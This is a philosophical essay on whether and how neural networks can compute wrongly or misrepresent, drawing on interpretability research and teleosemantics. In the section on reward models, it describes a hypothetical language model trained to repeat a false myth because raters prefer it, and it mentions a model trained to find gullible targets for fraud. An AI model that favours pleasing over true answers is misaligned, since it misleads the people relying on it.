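So far, "running an algorithm" has been an informal phrase. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make it precise. They start with a detailed model $L$ of the network and a simpler model $H$ of the algorithm. A map $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

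$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

For example, an algorithm might take four bits, check whether the first two match and whether the last two match, and return 1 if the two checks agree. In a network that Geiger and colleagues describe, two hidden units have equal values exactly when the first two bits match. A researcher can copy their values from a run in which those bits match into a run in which they don't. If the units carry out the first check, the network's output should change as the algorithm's would if someone set the result of that check to "match". An algorithm that gives the right outputs by other steps would fail this test.

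The exact form of this definition does not allow for mistakes. If the network and the algorithm give different results under even one intervention that the maps cover, the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network under those maps. We can say that a network runs an algorithm but sometimes gets it wrong only if we accept an approximate match. Researchers often do, and report the share of interventions for which the two agree. If they agree in 99% of cases, the other 1% could be errors in running that algorithm, or could be part of the exact computation of a slightly different function.

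When a network's outputs differ from those of the algorithm found inside it, the algorithm can always be treated as an incomplete description of the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) counts a simpler model as a faithful interpretation of a circuit if their outputs differ by no more than a tolerance $\eta$. Under this definition, every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, with zero difference. By choosing a tolerance, a researcher therefore decides how much of the network's behaviour the algorithm may leave out. That choice may be sensible for an explanation, but it doesn't show that the omitted behaviour was incorrect.

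The network that adds modulo 113 seems to support the first reading. When Nanda and colleagues replaced its scores with the five-wave formula, the penalty on test pairs fell from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$. The part that the formula leaves out looks like noise, since the network does better without it, but "better" here means closer to the sums. If we replaced the memorising network of Doshi and colleagues with pure addition, its agreement with the training labels would drop from near 100% to about 65%. Whether that replacement would improve the network depends on whether we judge it by the sums or by the training labels.

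### Several explanations of one network

The algorithm inside a network can set the standard for its outputs only if there is just one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether there is only one, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 parts of this network that would each compute XOR with everything else removed. For each part, they found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR.

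They also started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. For two candidate algorithms, they found 159 mappings that passed every intervention test, with at least one for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting with parts of the network rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

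These were toy networks, but later work suggests that the problem extends beyond them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different structures but interchangeable functions in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that analysts make and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable, so some circuits may differ in function as well as structure. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three families of pre-trained models and found that alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

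The large numbers make these results look more important for correctness than they are. All 85 parts of the XOR network compute XOR, and so do both algorithms, so anyone marking the outputs would give the same marks whichever one they used as the answer key. Rival explanations affect the marking only when they differ on some output. They do for the memorising network, because "it adds" fits about 83% of its answers and "it adds, with a list of exceptions" fits practically all.

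### Can a computer compute wrongly?

Philosophers of computing have debated a similar question about ordinary machines. Gualtiero Piccinini, who holds that a computer is a mechanism whose function is to compute, thinks that any theory of computation must explain miscomputation, in which a machine computes incorrectly. *Miscomputation* (Fresco and Primiero, 2013) classifies such cases, distinguishing errors of functioning, such as a hardware fault, from errors of design, such as a programmer's misunderstanding of what a client wanted.

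Joe Dewhurst replied in 2014 that errors of design are not miscomputations. If a programmer writes the wrong instructions and the machine carries them out, the mistake is the programmer's. He went further in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* (2020), arguing that, for a component, following a rule simply means responding to inputs as its physical structure dictates. If a logic gate built to compute AND changes in its sensitivity to voltage and now computes OR, it still responds as its structure dictates, so on this view it computes OR correctly. A gate too damaged to compute anything doesn't miscompute either.

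Dewhurst's argument depends on taking the rule from the gate's present structure. On that assumption his conclusion follows, and it applies equally to the network that answers 5, since 5 is exactly the output its weights determine. But he also calls the altered gate a malfunctioning component, which requires some idea of what the gate was supposed to do, and its present structure does not provide one. The structure may not even settle which function the gate computes. A gate that outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high computes AND if engineers use high voltage to represent 1, and OR if they use it to represent 0.

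Those who want to keep the notion of miscomputation therefore appeal to something beyond a system's present structure. Coelho Mollo explains in *Against computational perspectivalism* that Piccinini's account relies on natural teleology, the idea that parts of a system objectively have purposes. If a gate's function is to compute AND, it keeps that function even when it breaks and computes OR instead, so its OR outputs are wrong. Another option is to appeal to a specification, which lets engineers find some errors without knowing anything about addition. If a network's stored weights imply the answer 37 and a faulty chip returns 38, comparing the output with the weights exposes the fault, provided the chip is supposed to implement those weights. But the network that answers 5 has no such fault, since its chip and its weights agree.

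It is harder to appeal to a specification for a trained network. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, argue that a learned model has no proper functional specification of its own, because training produces the function that a designer would otherwise have written down. They propose assessing the model together with its training data and training program, and treating errors in the data as design errors. On this proposal, the false label 5 is a design error, but only because someone wanted the labels to be sums, since nothing in the list of pairs and labels marks that entry as wrong.

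Petricek (2017), in *Miscomputation in software*, presents a real case as a conversation among students. In January 2016, Google Translate began to translate "Russia" in Ukrainian text as "Mordor", the evil realm in *The Lord of the Rings*. It had learned this from the way some Ukrainians wrote after Russia annexed Crimea. One student says the program followed the specification of its learning algorithms, so there was no error. Another suggests that the real specification was to translate accurately, which the first dismisses as "more of a marketing slogan than a specification". A third thinks the type of error depends on whether Google fixed the data or the algorithm. None of them suggests settling this by examining the network's weights, and it is hard to see how that would help. An accurate account of the weights would show that the network had learned a usage that some writers really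 had.

### The case for the simplest algorithm

Defenders of the original reply can accept all this and still make a good argument that the standard is the function computed by the simplest abstraction that fits a network well, and that departures from it are errors. Choosing that abstraction is not arbitrary, because it predicts what the network will do with new inputs and under intervention. Méloux and colleagues object that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and that one extra node is a poor reason to dismiss a rival explanation. But the defenders need only a single function, and all the explanations of the XOR network give the same one.

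The memorising network is the best support for this view. A table of answers to all 9,409 pairs takes about 62,000 bits. The rule for addition takes very few bits, and a list of about 1,650 exceptions takes roughly 33,000, at 20 bits each. So even a researcher who had never heard of modular addition would have a good reason to describe the network as adding, with exceptions. She could then delete the least wavelike neurons and use the answers that changed to find most of the false labels in the training data without an answer key, which is more than the argument from behaviour would lead one to expect.

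However, this method works because Doshi and colleagues chose the false labels at random, so no simple rule could reproduce them. People's mistakes often follow a pattern. Suppose that whoever made the labels for addition modulo 113 subtracted 112 instead of 113 whenever a sum went past 112. The pair (100, 50) would have the label 38. A network could learn this rule without storing any exceptions, and 38 would count as correct under the simplest abstraction. The same would happen if annotators used the label "cat" for every raccoon facing away from the camera.

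When a simple abstraction fails to predict some of a network's outputs, researchers can fault either the abstraction or the network. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Mercury's orbit departed slightly from the path Newton's theory predicted. Nobody judged the orbit incorrect, and physicists eventually replaced the theory. Researchers could likewise correct the abstraction by including the exceptions. They fault the network instead when they want it to do addition.

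Defenders can answer that networks, unlike planets, have a function, and that training produced the adding circuit because it gave the right answers. That may be a better argument, but it relies on why the circuit exists rather than on how simple it is.

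## What makes an internal state wrong about the world?

Researchers who call a direction in a network's activations "the cat feature" usually mean that it represents cats. If it does, and it activates in response to a raccoon, that is a mistake inside the network, regardless of what anyone wanted from the outputs. Philosophers call this misrepresentation. For several decades they have tried to explain, in terms a biologist or physicist could accept, what makes a brain state represent one thing rather than another. The hardest part has been explaining how a state can represent something and still be wrong about it.

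In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) holds that a mismatch counts as misrepresentation only if it is a failure within the system's own organisation, not just in an observer's judgment. A false Wikipedia article doesn't meet this condition. One speaker in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue about interpretability, remarks that the article misrepresents only through the people who use it.

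### Carrying information

On the simplest theory, a state represents whatever it carries information about. Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer about temperature, because anyone who knows the one can be less uncertain about the other. For a condition of the world $X$ and an internal state $R$, the usual measure is their mutual information:

$$I(X;R) = \sum_{x,r} p(x,r)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,r)}{p(x)\,p(r)}$$

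The mutual information between two variables is zero when they are independent and higher when either is a good guide to the other. A successful probe shows that activations carry information about some property. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) observes that if carrying information were enough for representation, language models would face no special barrier to representing the world.

A state can carry full information and still be wrong. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who puts on prismatic glasses that flip the image. At first she reaches to the left for things on her right, and it is natural to say that her visual system misrepresents where they are. Suppose an object is equally likely to be on either side and her visual state always indicates the opposite one. The sum that gives the mutual information then has two non-zero terms,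 each equal to $\tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{1/2}{1/4} = \tfrac12$, for a total of one bit. The total is also one bit for someone without the glasses. Similarly, the outputs of a network that called every cat a dog and every dog a cat would carry complete information about which animal was which.

Fred Dretske, the best-known defender of informational theories, used a stricter notion of information, under which something carries the information that a cat is present only if a cat is present. If representing meant carrying information in this sense, no representation could be false.

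### A horse, or a cow at night

Jerry Fodor stated the standard version of this difficulty. Someone looks out of a window at night and mistakes a cow for a horse. The cow causes the state in her that horses usually cause. If that state represents whatever reliably causes it, it represents horses or cows at night. But the animal outside is a horse or a cow at night, so on this account she has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the logical term for an "or" statement.

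The dialogue about interpretability applies the problem to a network with an activation direction for horses. Suppose researchers test the direction on 1,000 photographs, of which 100 show horses, 50 show cows at night and 850 show other things. The direction rises for all the horses, for 40 of the cows and for nothing else. It classifies 960 photographs correctly as a detector of horses, and 990 as a detector of horses or cows at night. A researcher who chose the name that fit better would therefore count the 40 apparent errors as successes. The name "anything that makes this direction rise" would fit all 1,000 photographs, but it would make error impossible. So she can't tell from the correlations whether the responses to cows are errors or part of what the direction means.

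Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, add that a state also correlates with every step between the animal and the state, such as the light the animal reflects. If a direction represents a pattern of pixels rather than an animal, the raccoon in the camera-trap photograph doesn't make it wrong, because the pattern is there. They also cite a mathematical result that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and properties grows with the size of the model. A correlation is therefore weaker evidence of representation in a large model than in a small one.

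Stray firings can come from the method researchers use to find features. As a reader of the dialogue points out, they often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations down into simpler parts. The autoencoder may produce a "cat" feature that rises for raccoons when the first network's own cat detector doesn't. The first network may also have later circuitry that corrects the error. Better measurements and interventions can settle such cases but can't solve the disjunction problem, which also arises when a direction the network uses really does rise for cows at night.

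### What a state is for

The most popular answer is teleosemantics, which explains what a state represents by its function, in the sense that a heart's function is to pump blood. A heart also makes noise, but Ruth Garrett Millikan, who developed the theory in the 1980s, argued that only the pumping helps to explain why animals have hearts, because it kept their ancestors alive. A heart that stops still has that function, so we can say it has failed. Similarly, if a brain state exists because it helped an animal's ancestors respond to horses, it represents horses, and it misrepresents when a cow sets it off. Dretske came to a related view, in which learning can give an internal indicator the function of indicating something.

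A history of selection doesn't always pick out a single function. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which in a pond are mostly insects. The function of the state that triggers the snap may be to mark food or to mark small, dark, moving things. Millikan holds that the state represents food, since only food does the frog any good. Karen Neander, another leading defender of teleosemantics, held that it represents something small, dark and moving, since that is what the frog's visual system can detect. If the frog snaps at a lead pellet that an experimenter flicks past it, the state is wrong according to Millikan and right according to Neander.

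Neural networks have no evolutionary ancestors, but Nicholas Shea's version of the theory (2018) allows learning and design to confer functions too. Weights that increase activation along a direction in response to horses lower the penalty on photographs labelled "horse", so training strengthens them. The dialogue concludes that researchers who want to know what a direction represents must find out what training optimised it for, as well as what it does. Even a complete description of the finished network's parts and causal steps leaves out this history.

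One reader of the dialogue doubts that past selection can make the response to the cow a malfunction. If nobody's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, nothing selected against responding to one. The reader suggests looking at later selection instead. If a friend corrects the mistake and the state stops responding to cows at night, it had been malfunctioning. Strangely, the errors of a network whose weights never change after release would then never count as malfunctions, because nothing would select against them. Defenders of teleosemantics have a better answer: the state exists because of past encounters with horses, not with cows at night.

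This answer fails if annotators labelled some of the training raccoons "cat". The penalty fell when activation along the "cat" direction rose for those raccoons, just as it did for cats, so they are part of the reason the direction exists. If its function is therefore to mark whatever annotators call cats, its response to a similar raccoon in a new photograph is not an error.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe an imaginary neural network called SmartCredit, which a bank uses to assess mortgage applicants. It gives an applicant called Lucie a credit score of 550, and the bank turns her down. The programmers trained SmartCredit on millions of old cases by comparing its scores with those of human assessors. If training alone fixes the program's function, that function is to reproduce the assessors' scores. Lucie's score of 550 would then be correct if an assessor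 would have given it, even if she would have repaid the loan in full.

Since Shea accepts design as a source of functions, his defenders can appeal to what the designers wanted. The biologists wanted to find cats, and the bank presumably wanted to know who would repay. This gives the expected verdict in both cases, but it takes the standard from people's intentions, so the training history matters only as the means they used. Anyone who wants to explain *all* representation in natural terms also has to explain how the designers' intentions can be about cats.

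### Error as bad prediction

Another reader of the dialogue proposes doing without functions. The horse state that the cow sets off would then be mistaken only if it led to bad predictions, for example about what a flashlight would reveal. If the observer thinks brown fur and black-and-white patches are equally likely, her state may mean "horse or cow at night", but if she confidently expects a horse and then sees a cow, she was wrong. One clear advantage of this proposal over the appeal to natural selection is that it allows for mistakes about things that never mattered to anyone's survival, such as whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet.

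This proposal faces the disjunction problem too, because an expectation is also an internal state. We still have to explain what makes it an expectation of brown fur rather than of "brown fur, or black-and-white patches on a cow that looked like a horse". The proposal also helps little with an image classifier, which returns a label and makes no further predictions about the animal.

A language model predicts the next token, and anyone can compare the prediction with the token that comes next in the text. This comparison needs no theory of what internal states represent, but it only detects errors about text. If a text contains a false sentence and the model predicts that sentence, the model has made no error of this kind.

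### Text, truth or approval

If training gives a language model's states their function, we need to know what that function is. The first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, uses next-token prediction. Take the words "From the Moon, the Great Wall of China is", and suppose that "visible", which is false, comes next in eight out of ten training texts and "invisible" in the other two. A model that assigns the two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average penalty of

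$$-(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.50$$

A model that favours the truth by the same margin does much worse:

$$-(0.8 \ln 0.2 + 0.2 \ln 0.8) \approx 1.33$$

The penalty here is lowest when the model's probabilities match the texts. Predicting "visible" is a success if the function of the model's states is to predict text, and a failure if their function is to state truths. Truth is still useful in pretraining, because astronomy textbooks may continue the sentence correctly, and a model that can distinguish what is true from what people commonly say will predict both kinds of text better. But such a model would write "visible" where that word is likely.

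Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, call next-token prediction the proximate function of a language model. They doubt that this function can normally tie the model's states to anything outside language, so they look for a further one in later training with human feedback. There, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and human workers rank them by norms that typically include truthfulness, which requires an answer to fit the facts. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings, and adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the language model acquires the function of producing true statements, and that it misrepresents whenever it produces a false one.

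This argument doesn't require the model to be accurate. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare it to a prey animal that often mistakes harmless things for predators. If fleeing uses one unit of energy and being caught is as bad as losing 1,000, the animal should flee whenever the chance of a predator is above one in 1,000. When the chance is one in 100, it should flee, even though 99 alarms in 100 are false. The alarm can still represent predators, because the rare true alarms explain why animals have it.

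Coelho Mollo and Millière also think it doesn't matter that a model has only read text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only through others, but their thoughts are still about uranium. The journal version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), requires only that a state have suitable causal and informational relations to the world and a history of selection that gives it the function of carrying that information. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects that such conditions only describe how a state might connect with the world, and that a description of a connection is not the connection itself. But Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that some models meet the conditions, and a model could meet them whether or not anyone had described them.

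The weak point is the selection. The facts affect the reward model only through the rankings. In the usual method, the reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and training fits the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose many of the raters believe the myth about the Great Wall, and the false answer is preferred in seven comparisons out of ten. Its fitted score is then higher than the true answer's by $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, and the next stage of training makes the model more likely to give it. The false answer fails by the developers' instructions but succeeds at pleasing the raters, which is what training selected for. The problem is the same as with the raccoons that annotators called cats. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that the developers told the raters to reward truth, but then the standard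 comes from those instructions. Their argument works better where a program checks the answer itself, for instance by doing the sum, because the reward then doesn't depend on what a rater believes.

CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, misclassified an apple because of a paper label stuck on it. Coelho Mollo and Millière see no obvious way for such training to give a network a function tied to the world. If they are right, their theory implies that CLIP did not misrepresent the apple, although its answer was still wrong for anyone who wanted to know what the object was.

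They make a more tentative case for Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello. The legal moves depend on where the discs are, so a state that tracks the board helps to predict the next move, and training may have selected it for that reason. As long as the records contain only legal games, predicting the text and getting the board right rarely conflict. But people write down falsehoods about the Great Wall, and a good predictor of text has to reproduce them.

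### A copy with no history

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing an exact duplicate of a human being. This "Swampman" would behave like an ordinary person, but neither evolution nor learning would have shaped him, so on the standard version of teleosemantics his internal states would represent nothing. Landau and Keren consider the case especially relevant to artificial systems.

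A faulty disk could, by chance, write a file containing exactly the weights of a trained classifier. An ordinary copy exists only because of the trained original, so it can plausibly inherit the original's functions, but this file could not. Probes and interventions would give the same results on both networks. Yet if both were shown a raccoon, only the trained one would misrepresent it.

Shea accepts that Swampman's states would represent nothing determinate at first, but thinks they would begin to once Swampman interacted with his surroundings and learned from feedback. The accidental classifier can't learn if its weights are fixed, though people might keep it in service because it was useful, and this could count as a kind of selection. Someone who finds that too weak could ignore history and base functions on present use. The classifier would then have functions as soon as somebody relied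 on it, but they would vary with the user. The raccoon would be an error for a biologist who counts cats, but not for one who only discards empty frames.

Swampman is a problem for a theory of what representation is, but it matters less for judging whether outputs are correct. A biologist counting cats has the same reason to reject the label "cat" for a raccoon whichever file produced the label.

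### Testing for a representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned ideas from this debate into tests for language models. She proposed that activations represent a property of the input only if they carry information about it, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property.

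An experimenter could apply the criteria to grammatical number using the words "The keys to the cabinet", which a model should continue with "are", not "is". To test for information, she would train a probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones using the model's activations, then check it on new sentences. To test for use, she would remove the difference the probe relies on, for example by setting the activations along the relevant direction to their average value in every sentence. If the model then produced the wrong verb more often, it had been using the information.

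To test whether the state could misrepresent the sentence, she would keep the words the same and replace the activations along that direction with those from "The key to the cabinets". If the model then continued with "is", she would have produced a state that was wrong about the sentence and had the effect expected of such a mistake. Geiger and colleagues call this kind of patching an interchange intervention. Its advantage over steering is that it uses only values that the network reaches on real inputs.

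Harding included the last criterion, on misrepresentation, because representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that neither explains anything alone, so it leaves misrepresentation out of its criteria. It also objects that Harding ties representation to one task at a time, which makes the concept less useful for explaining what a model does across many tasks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which adapts her approach to beliefs, also finds the criterion redundant for its purposes.

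The criterion is worth keeping, but a state can pass it without representing the property the experimenter chose. Suppose the direction often indicates "singular" for "The keys to the cabinet", and the model then writes "is". The state is wrong if it represents the number of the subject, but right if it represents the number of the nearest noun. More sentences can separate these two hypotheses. They can't rule out every mixed property, such as "the number of the subject in short sentences and of the nearest noun in long ones", because some mixed property will fit any pattern of errors. The tests are good at eliminating directions that carry information the model never uses, and they show that a state could be wrong *if* it represented the chosen property. To show that it does represent that property, the experimenter needs something more, such as a function.

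The property that an internal state represents may not have a name. In a blog post with the same title as their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states may be partly or wholly alien. A model may track features that matter for prediction or reward without dividing up the world as people do. An experimenter who tests only for human categories could then mistake a state that accurately represents an alien category for one that misrepresents a human category.

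### "Selected for" and "ought"

Suppose, however, that training has given a state one definite function, marking cats. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that such a function supplies what Neander called "descriptive normativity". A function gives us more than a correlation because we can use it to sort the state's responses into successes and failures, even if most of them are failures. This is an advantage of teleosemantics over informational theories, which can't do this. But the sorting only describes how the state's responses compare with the effects that explain its existence.

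Whether a state performs its function is separate from whether anyone should want it to. Suppose criminals train a model to write fraudulent emails and reward it whenever a recipient sends money. One of its states has the function of marking gullible people. When that state rises for a cautious person, it is in error because it has failed to do what training selected it for, but nobody ought to repair it. Conversely, if training selected the states of the model that repeats the Great Wall myth for pleasing raters who believe it, those states are performing their function, but the developers should still change them.

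Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, makes a related point about simple automatic controllers. Engineers tune them until they guide some process successfully, much as developers tune a language model, and in both cases a human judges what counts as success. Teleosemanticists could fairly answer that natural selection made hearts without any judge, but people chose a network's training data, penalty and stopping point, and they could have chosen differently. The network's function reflects what they selected for. We can't learn from that function whether they selected for the right thing, and critics of naturalism argue that we can't learn it from any other natural fact either.

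## Can standards of correctness be reduced to natural facts?

Naturalists hold that we can explain correctness and meaning completely in terms of the kinds of facts the natural sciences describe, such as facts about causes, behaviour and selection. The normativity objection is that an account of what a system does or would do leaves out what it ought to do. Philosophers have debated this objection mainly in the theory of knowledge, where they ask whether science can explain what makes a belief justified, and in the theory of meaning, where they ask whether it can explain what makes the use of a word correct.

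### Psychology in place of a theory of knowledge

From Descartes onward, philosophers looked for criteria that separate justified beliefs from the rest. Descartes hoped to deduce everything else from beliefs that nobody could doubt. W. V. Quine argued in "Epistemology Naturalized" (1969) that this could not work, since nobody can deduce a scientific theory from observations. "Why not settle for psychology?" he asked, proposing to study how people actually get from patterns of light and other sensory stimulation to a theory of the three-dimensional world. Interpretability researchers study networks in much the same way, by investigating what happens between input and output.

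Kim (1988), in *What Is "Naturalized Epistemology"?*, replied that Quine had changed the subject. Psychologists can study how sensory input causes a person to form a theory, but whether the input is good *evidence* for the theory is a separate question. The causal patterns vary between species, which process information differently, but the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis does not. Suppose one image classifier labels a photograph "raccoon" because of the ringed tail, and another does so because most training photographs from that camera showed raccoons. The ringed tail is strong evidence of a raccoon in both cases, even though the second network doesn't use it. Researchers can discover by intervention what each output depends on, but they also need a view about what counts as evidence for what before they can call the tail or the camera the better reason for the label.

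Wilfrid Sellars had made a similar point in 1956. He wrote that saying someone knows something places her in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, and that no empirical description of her can place her there. For Kim, too, knowledge requires justification, so a psychology that leaves it out is not about knowledge.

Kim also argued that Quine's psychologist could not even record her subject's beliefs without making evaluations. To work out what someone believes, an interpreter has to assume that his beliefs are mostly coherent and keep asking what it would be reasonable for him to think. The psychologist could avoid this by recording only the states of his neurons, but then she would no longer be studying beliefs. However, as Robert Audi suggested, an interpreter may need norms of rationality to *find out* what people believe even if believing is itself a natural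 state. Kim answered that the psychologist still has to find out what her subject believes, so she cannot do without norms. That is a fair point about her methods, but it does not refute naturalism about belief.

Justification still depends on the facts, in a way philosophers call supervenience. Kim held that two beliefs alike in every factual respect cannot differ in whether they are justified, just as two cars with the same performance, reliability and comfort cannot differ in how good they are. He even required philosophers to state the criteria of justification in purely descriptive terms, but he rejected the further claim that being justified is the same thing as having some descriptive property. Someone who takes this view of correctness can mark a classifier's outputs by observing which animal was there and which word the network returned, without any extra "normative" data. She only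 denies that "correct" *means* the same as any description of what she found.

### Norms as engineering advice

Quine denied that he had abandoned norms. He later called normative epistemology a branch of engineering, "the technology of truth-seeking". Engineers use physics and geology to work out what loads a bridge ought to bear, given the goal of keeping it up. A norm of belief is likewise advice about how to reach a goal. For example, people who want true beliefs about the future should ignore soothsayers, and whether that advice is good is a matter of fact once the goal is stated.

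Wrenn (2006), in *Epistemology as Engineering?*, gives a less trivial example from neuroscience. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood flow in the brain, not the electrical signals neurons use to process information. In 2001 researchers measured both at once and found that blood flow tracked the input to a brain area and the processing within it, but not the signals the area sends out. So scientists ought to use fMRI to find areas that are receiving or processing information, but not areas that are producing output. Interpretability has similar norms. A researcher who wants to know whether a network uses some piece of information ought to intervene on the activations rather than rely on a probe alone.

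To see how far this reply goes, Wrenn separates seven versions of the normativity objection:

| Version | What a scientific theory of knowledge supposedly cannot supply | Does the engineering reply answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Any normative conclusions | Yes |
| Evaluative | Conclusions about what is better or worse | Yes |
| Prescriptive | Conclusions about what to do | Yes |
| Hypothetical | Advice for people who have a certain goal | Yes |
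| Categorical | Norms that hold whatever anyone's goals are | No |
| External well-motivated | Advice that serves goals worth having | Not by itself |
| Internal well-motivated | Its own explanation of why those goals are worth having | No |

The last two versions concern the worth of the goal. It may be true that people who want to get the most out of heroin should take it with friends, and that people who want to get the most out of dinner should eat it with friends, but only the advice about dinner serves a goal worth having. Similarly, engineers could give the owners of the model that writes fraudulent emails excellent advice on finding gullible people, but the goal would still not be worth having.

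Quine seems to have thought that the only norms epistemology needs are advice about how to achieve our goals. Wrenn points out that Quine's only apparent reason was that his epistemology provides no other kind. Hilary Kornblith, another naturalist, argued that true beliefs are worth having because people need them to get almost anything else they want. This is a good reason to care about truth in general, though it applies less well to trivial truths. Stephen Stich has denied that truth is worth pursuing at all.

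The unanswered versions matter less for marking a network's outputs than for a theory of knowledge, because the goal can be taken as given. Bridge engineers don't have to prove that people should cross rivers. Likewise, a biologist who wants to count cats already has a goal, and labeling a raccoon "cat" frustrates it. The more awkward problem is that facts about means and ends exist for every goal, including goals nobody has. Wrenn observes that hammers make bad wings even if nobody ever tries to fly one, because how well a means serves an end is a causal matter, whether or not anyone has that end. By the same reasoning, "cat" is a bad label for the raccoon if the goal is to count cats and a good one if the goal is to reproduce annotators' mistakes. Engineers can establish both facts, but someone has to choose which goal to mark the outputs against.

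Miłkowski (2010), in *Making Naturalised Epistemology (Slightly) Normative*, applies the engineering reply to the parts of artificial cognitive systems. He says a part malfunctions when it fails to do what it was selected for in the system's design. He rejects the simpler view that a part's function is whatever it contributes to the system's behaviour, because the parts of a broken television still contribute to its behaviour by keeping the screen black. He also prefers design to the history of selection that teleosemantics relies on, since the first prototype of a machine has no such history. (A trained network does have one, even if it is the first of its kind.) The norms remain conditional, since a broken television violates no duty and is only useless to people who want to watch it.

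Miłkowski's account fits hand-built machines better than trained networks, because the designers of trained networks rarely assign functions to individual neurons. They do have an aim for the network as a whole, and at that level his account leads to the same conclusion as Quine's.

### Usefulness in place of truth

Paul Churchland extended Quine's programme to neural networks. In *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989), he argued that knowledge lies in the weights of a brain or an artificial network rather than in sentence-like beliefs. The weights divide the space of possible activations into regions around typical cases, or prototypes. One of his examples was a network trained to distinguish the sonar echoes of naval mines from those of rocks. After training, mine echoes produced activations in one region and rock echoes in another, and recognising a mine consisted in producing an activation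 in the right region. Because truth is a property of sentences, Churchland doubted that it could be the basic measure of success for a system whose knowledge lies in its weights. He instead judged success by how well the system's representations serve prediction and action.

The standard criticism is that this account separates good representations from bad ones only by what they are useful for. Suppose two sonar networks each classify 100 mines and 100 rocks. One finds every mine but also calls 20 of the rocks mines, so it is right 90% of the time. The other misses two mines but makes no other mistakes, so it is right 99% of the time. The captain of a ship that must cross the area should prefer the first network, and a geologist surveying the rocks should prefer the second. If success is usefulness, it makes no sense to ask which network represents the seabed better without specifying a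 purpose.

Churchland could accept this, and it would not surprise engineers, who routinely weigh different kinds of error against each other. But usefulness does not replace truth as completely as his account requires. The first network is useful to the captain because, in a hundred cases, it never fails to report a mine that is there. Anyone who explains its usefulness has to say how its outputs compare with what is on the seabed.

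In *Plato's Camera* (2012), Churchland relied more on a comparison with maps. A network's activation space represents some part of the world well if the distances between its regions match the similarities between the things there. This standard is closer to accuracy than to usefulness, but it leaves open which things the map represents. The echoes in the sonar experiment came from a rock and from a metal cylinder that stood in for a mine. The same region of activations could map metal cylinders very well and mines poorly. The only reason to judge the network by how well it maps mines is that the experimenters cared about mines.

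### Does "correct" imply "ought"?

In the theory of meaning, Kripke thought this objection lay beneath his arguments from finiteness and error. He called the relation between what a person means by "plus" and her later answers "normative, not descriptive". If she means addition and intends to stick to that meaning, she *should* answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57, even if she is tired and *will* answer 5.

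Paul Boghossian turned this into a general argument in "The Rule-Following Considerations" (1989). If the word "green" means green, it applies correctly to green things and incorrectly to everything else. So every fact about meaning implies many facts about correct and incorrect use. Boghossian took these to be normative, and concluded that anyone who identifies meaning with a natural fact, such as a disposition, must show how that fact could imply them.

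Anandi Hattiangadi, in "Is Meaning Normative?" (2006), accepted that meaningful words have conditions of correct use but denied that anything normative follows. "Correct" may mean only that something meets a standard. Suppose a fairground ride admits only children taller than 120 centimetres. A tape measure settles whether a child meets the standard, and a child of 110 centimetres has done nothing wrong. Similarly, saying that "cat" is correct of cats and incorrect of raccoons only sorts outputs into two groups. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss defend a similar position in "Against Content Normativity" (2009). They hold that a statement's semantic correctness is something like its truth, and that its truth doesn't oblige anyone to make it.

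Language models provide good examples for this side. Suppose a teacher asks a model for a plausible wrong answer for a quiz about space, and the model writes "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon". The model wrote what it should have, even though the sentence is false. Boghossian's defenders can reply that the model did not assert the sentence. That seems right, but it concedes the main point, because the words mean the same in a quiz as in an encyclopedia. If the model ought to avoid the sentence only in the encyclopedia, the "ought" comes from the task of informing people and not from the meaning of the words.

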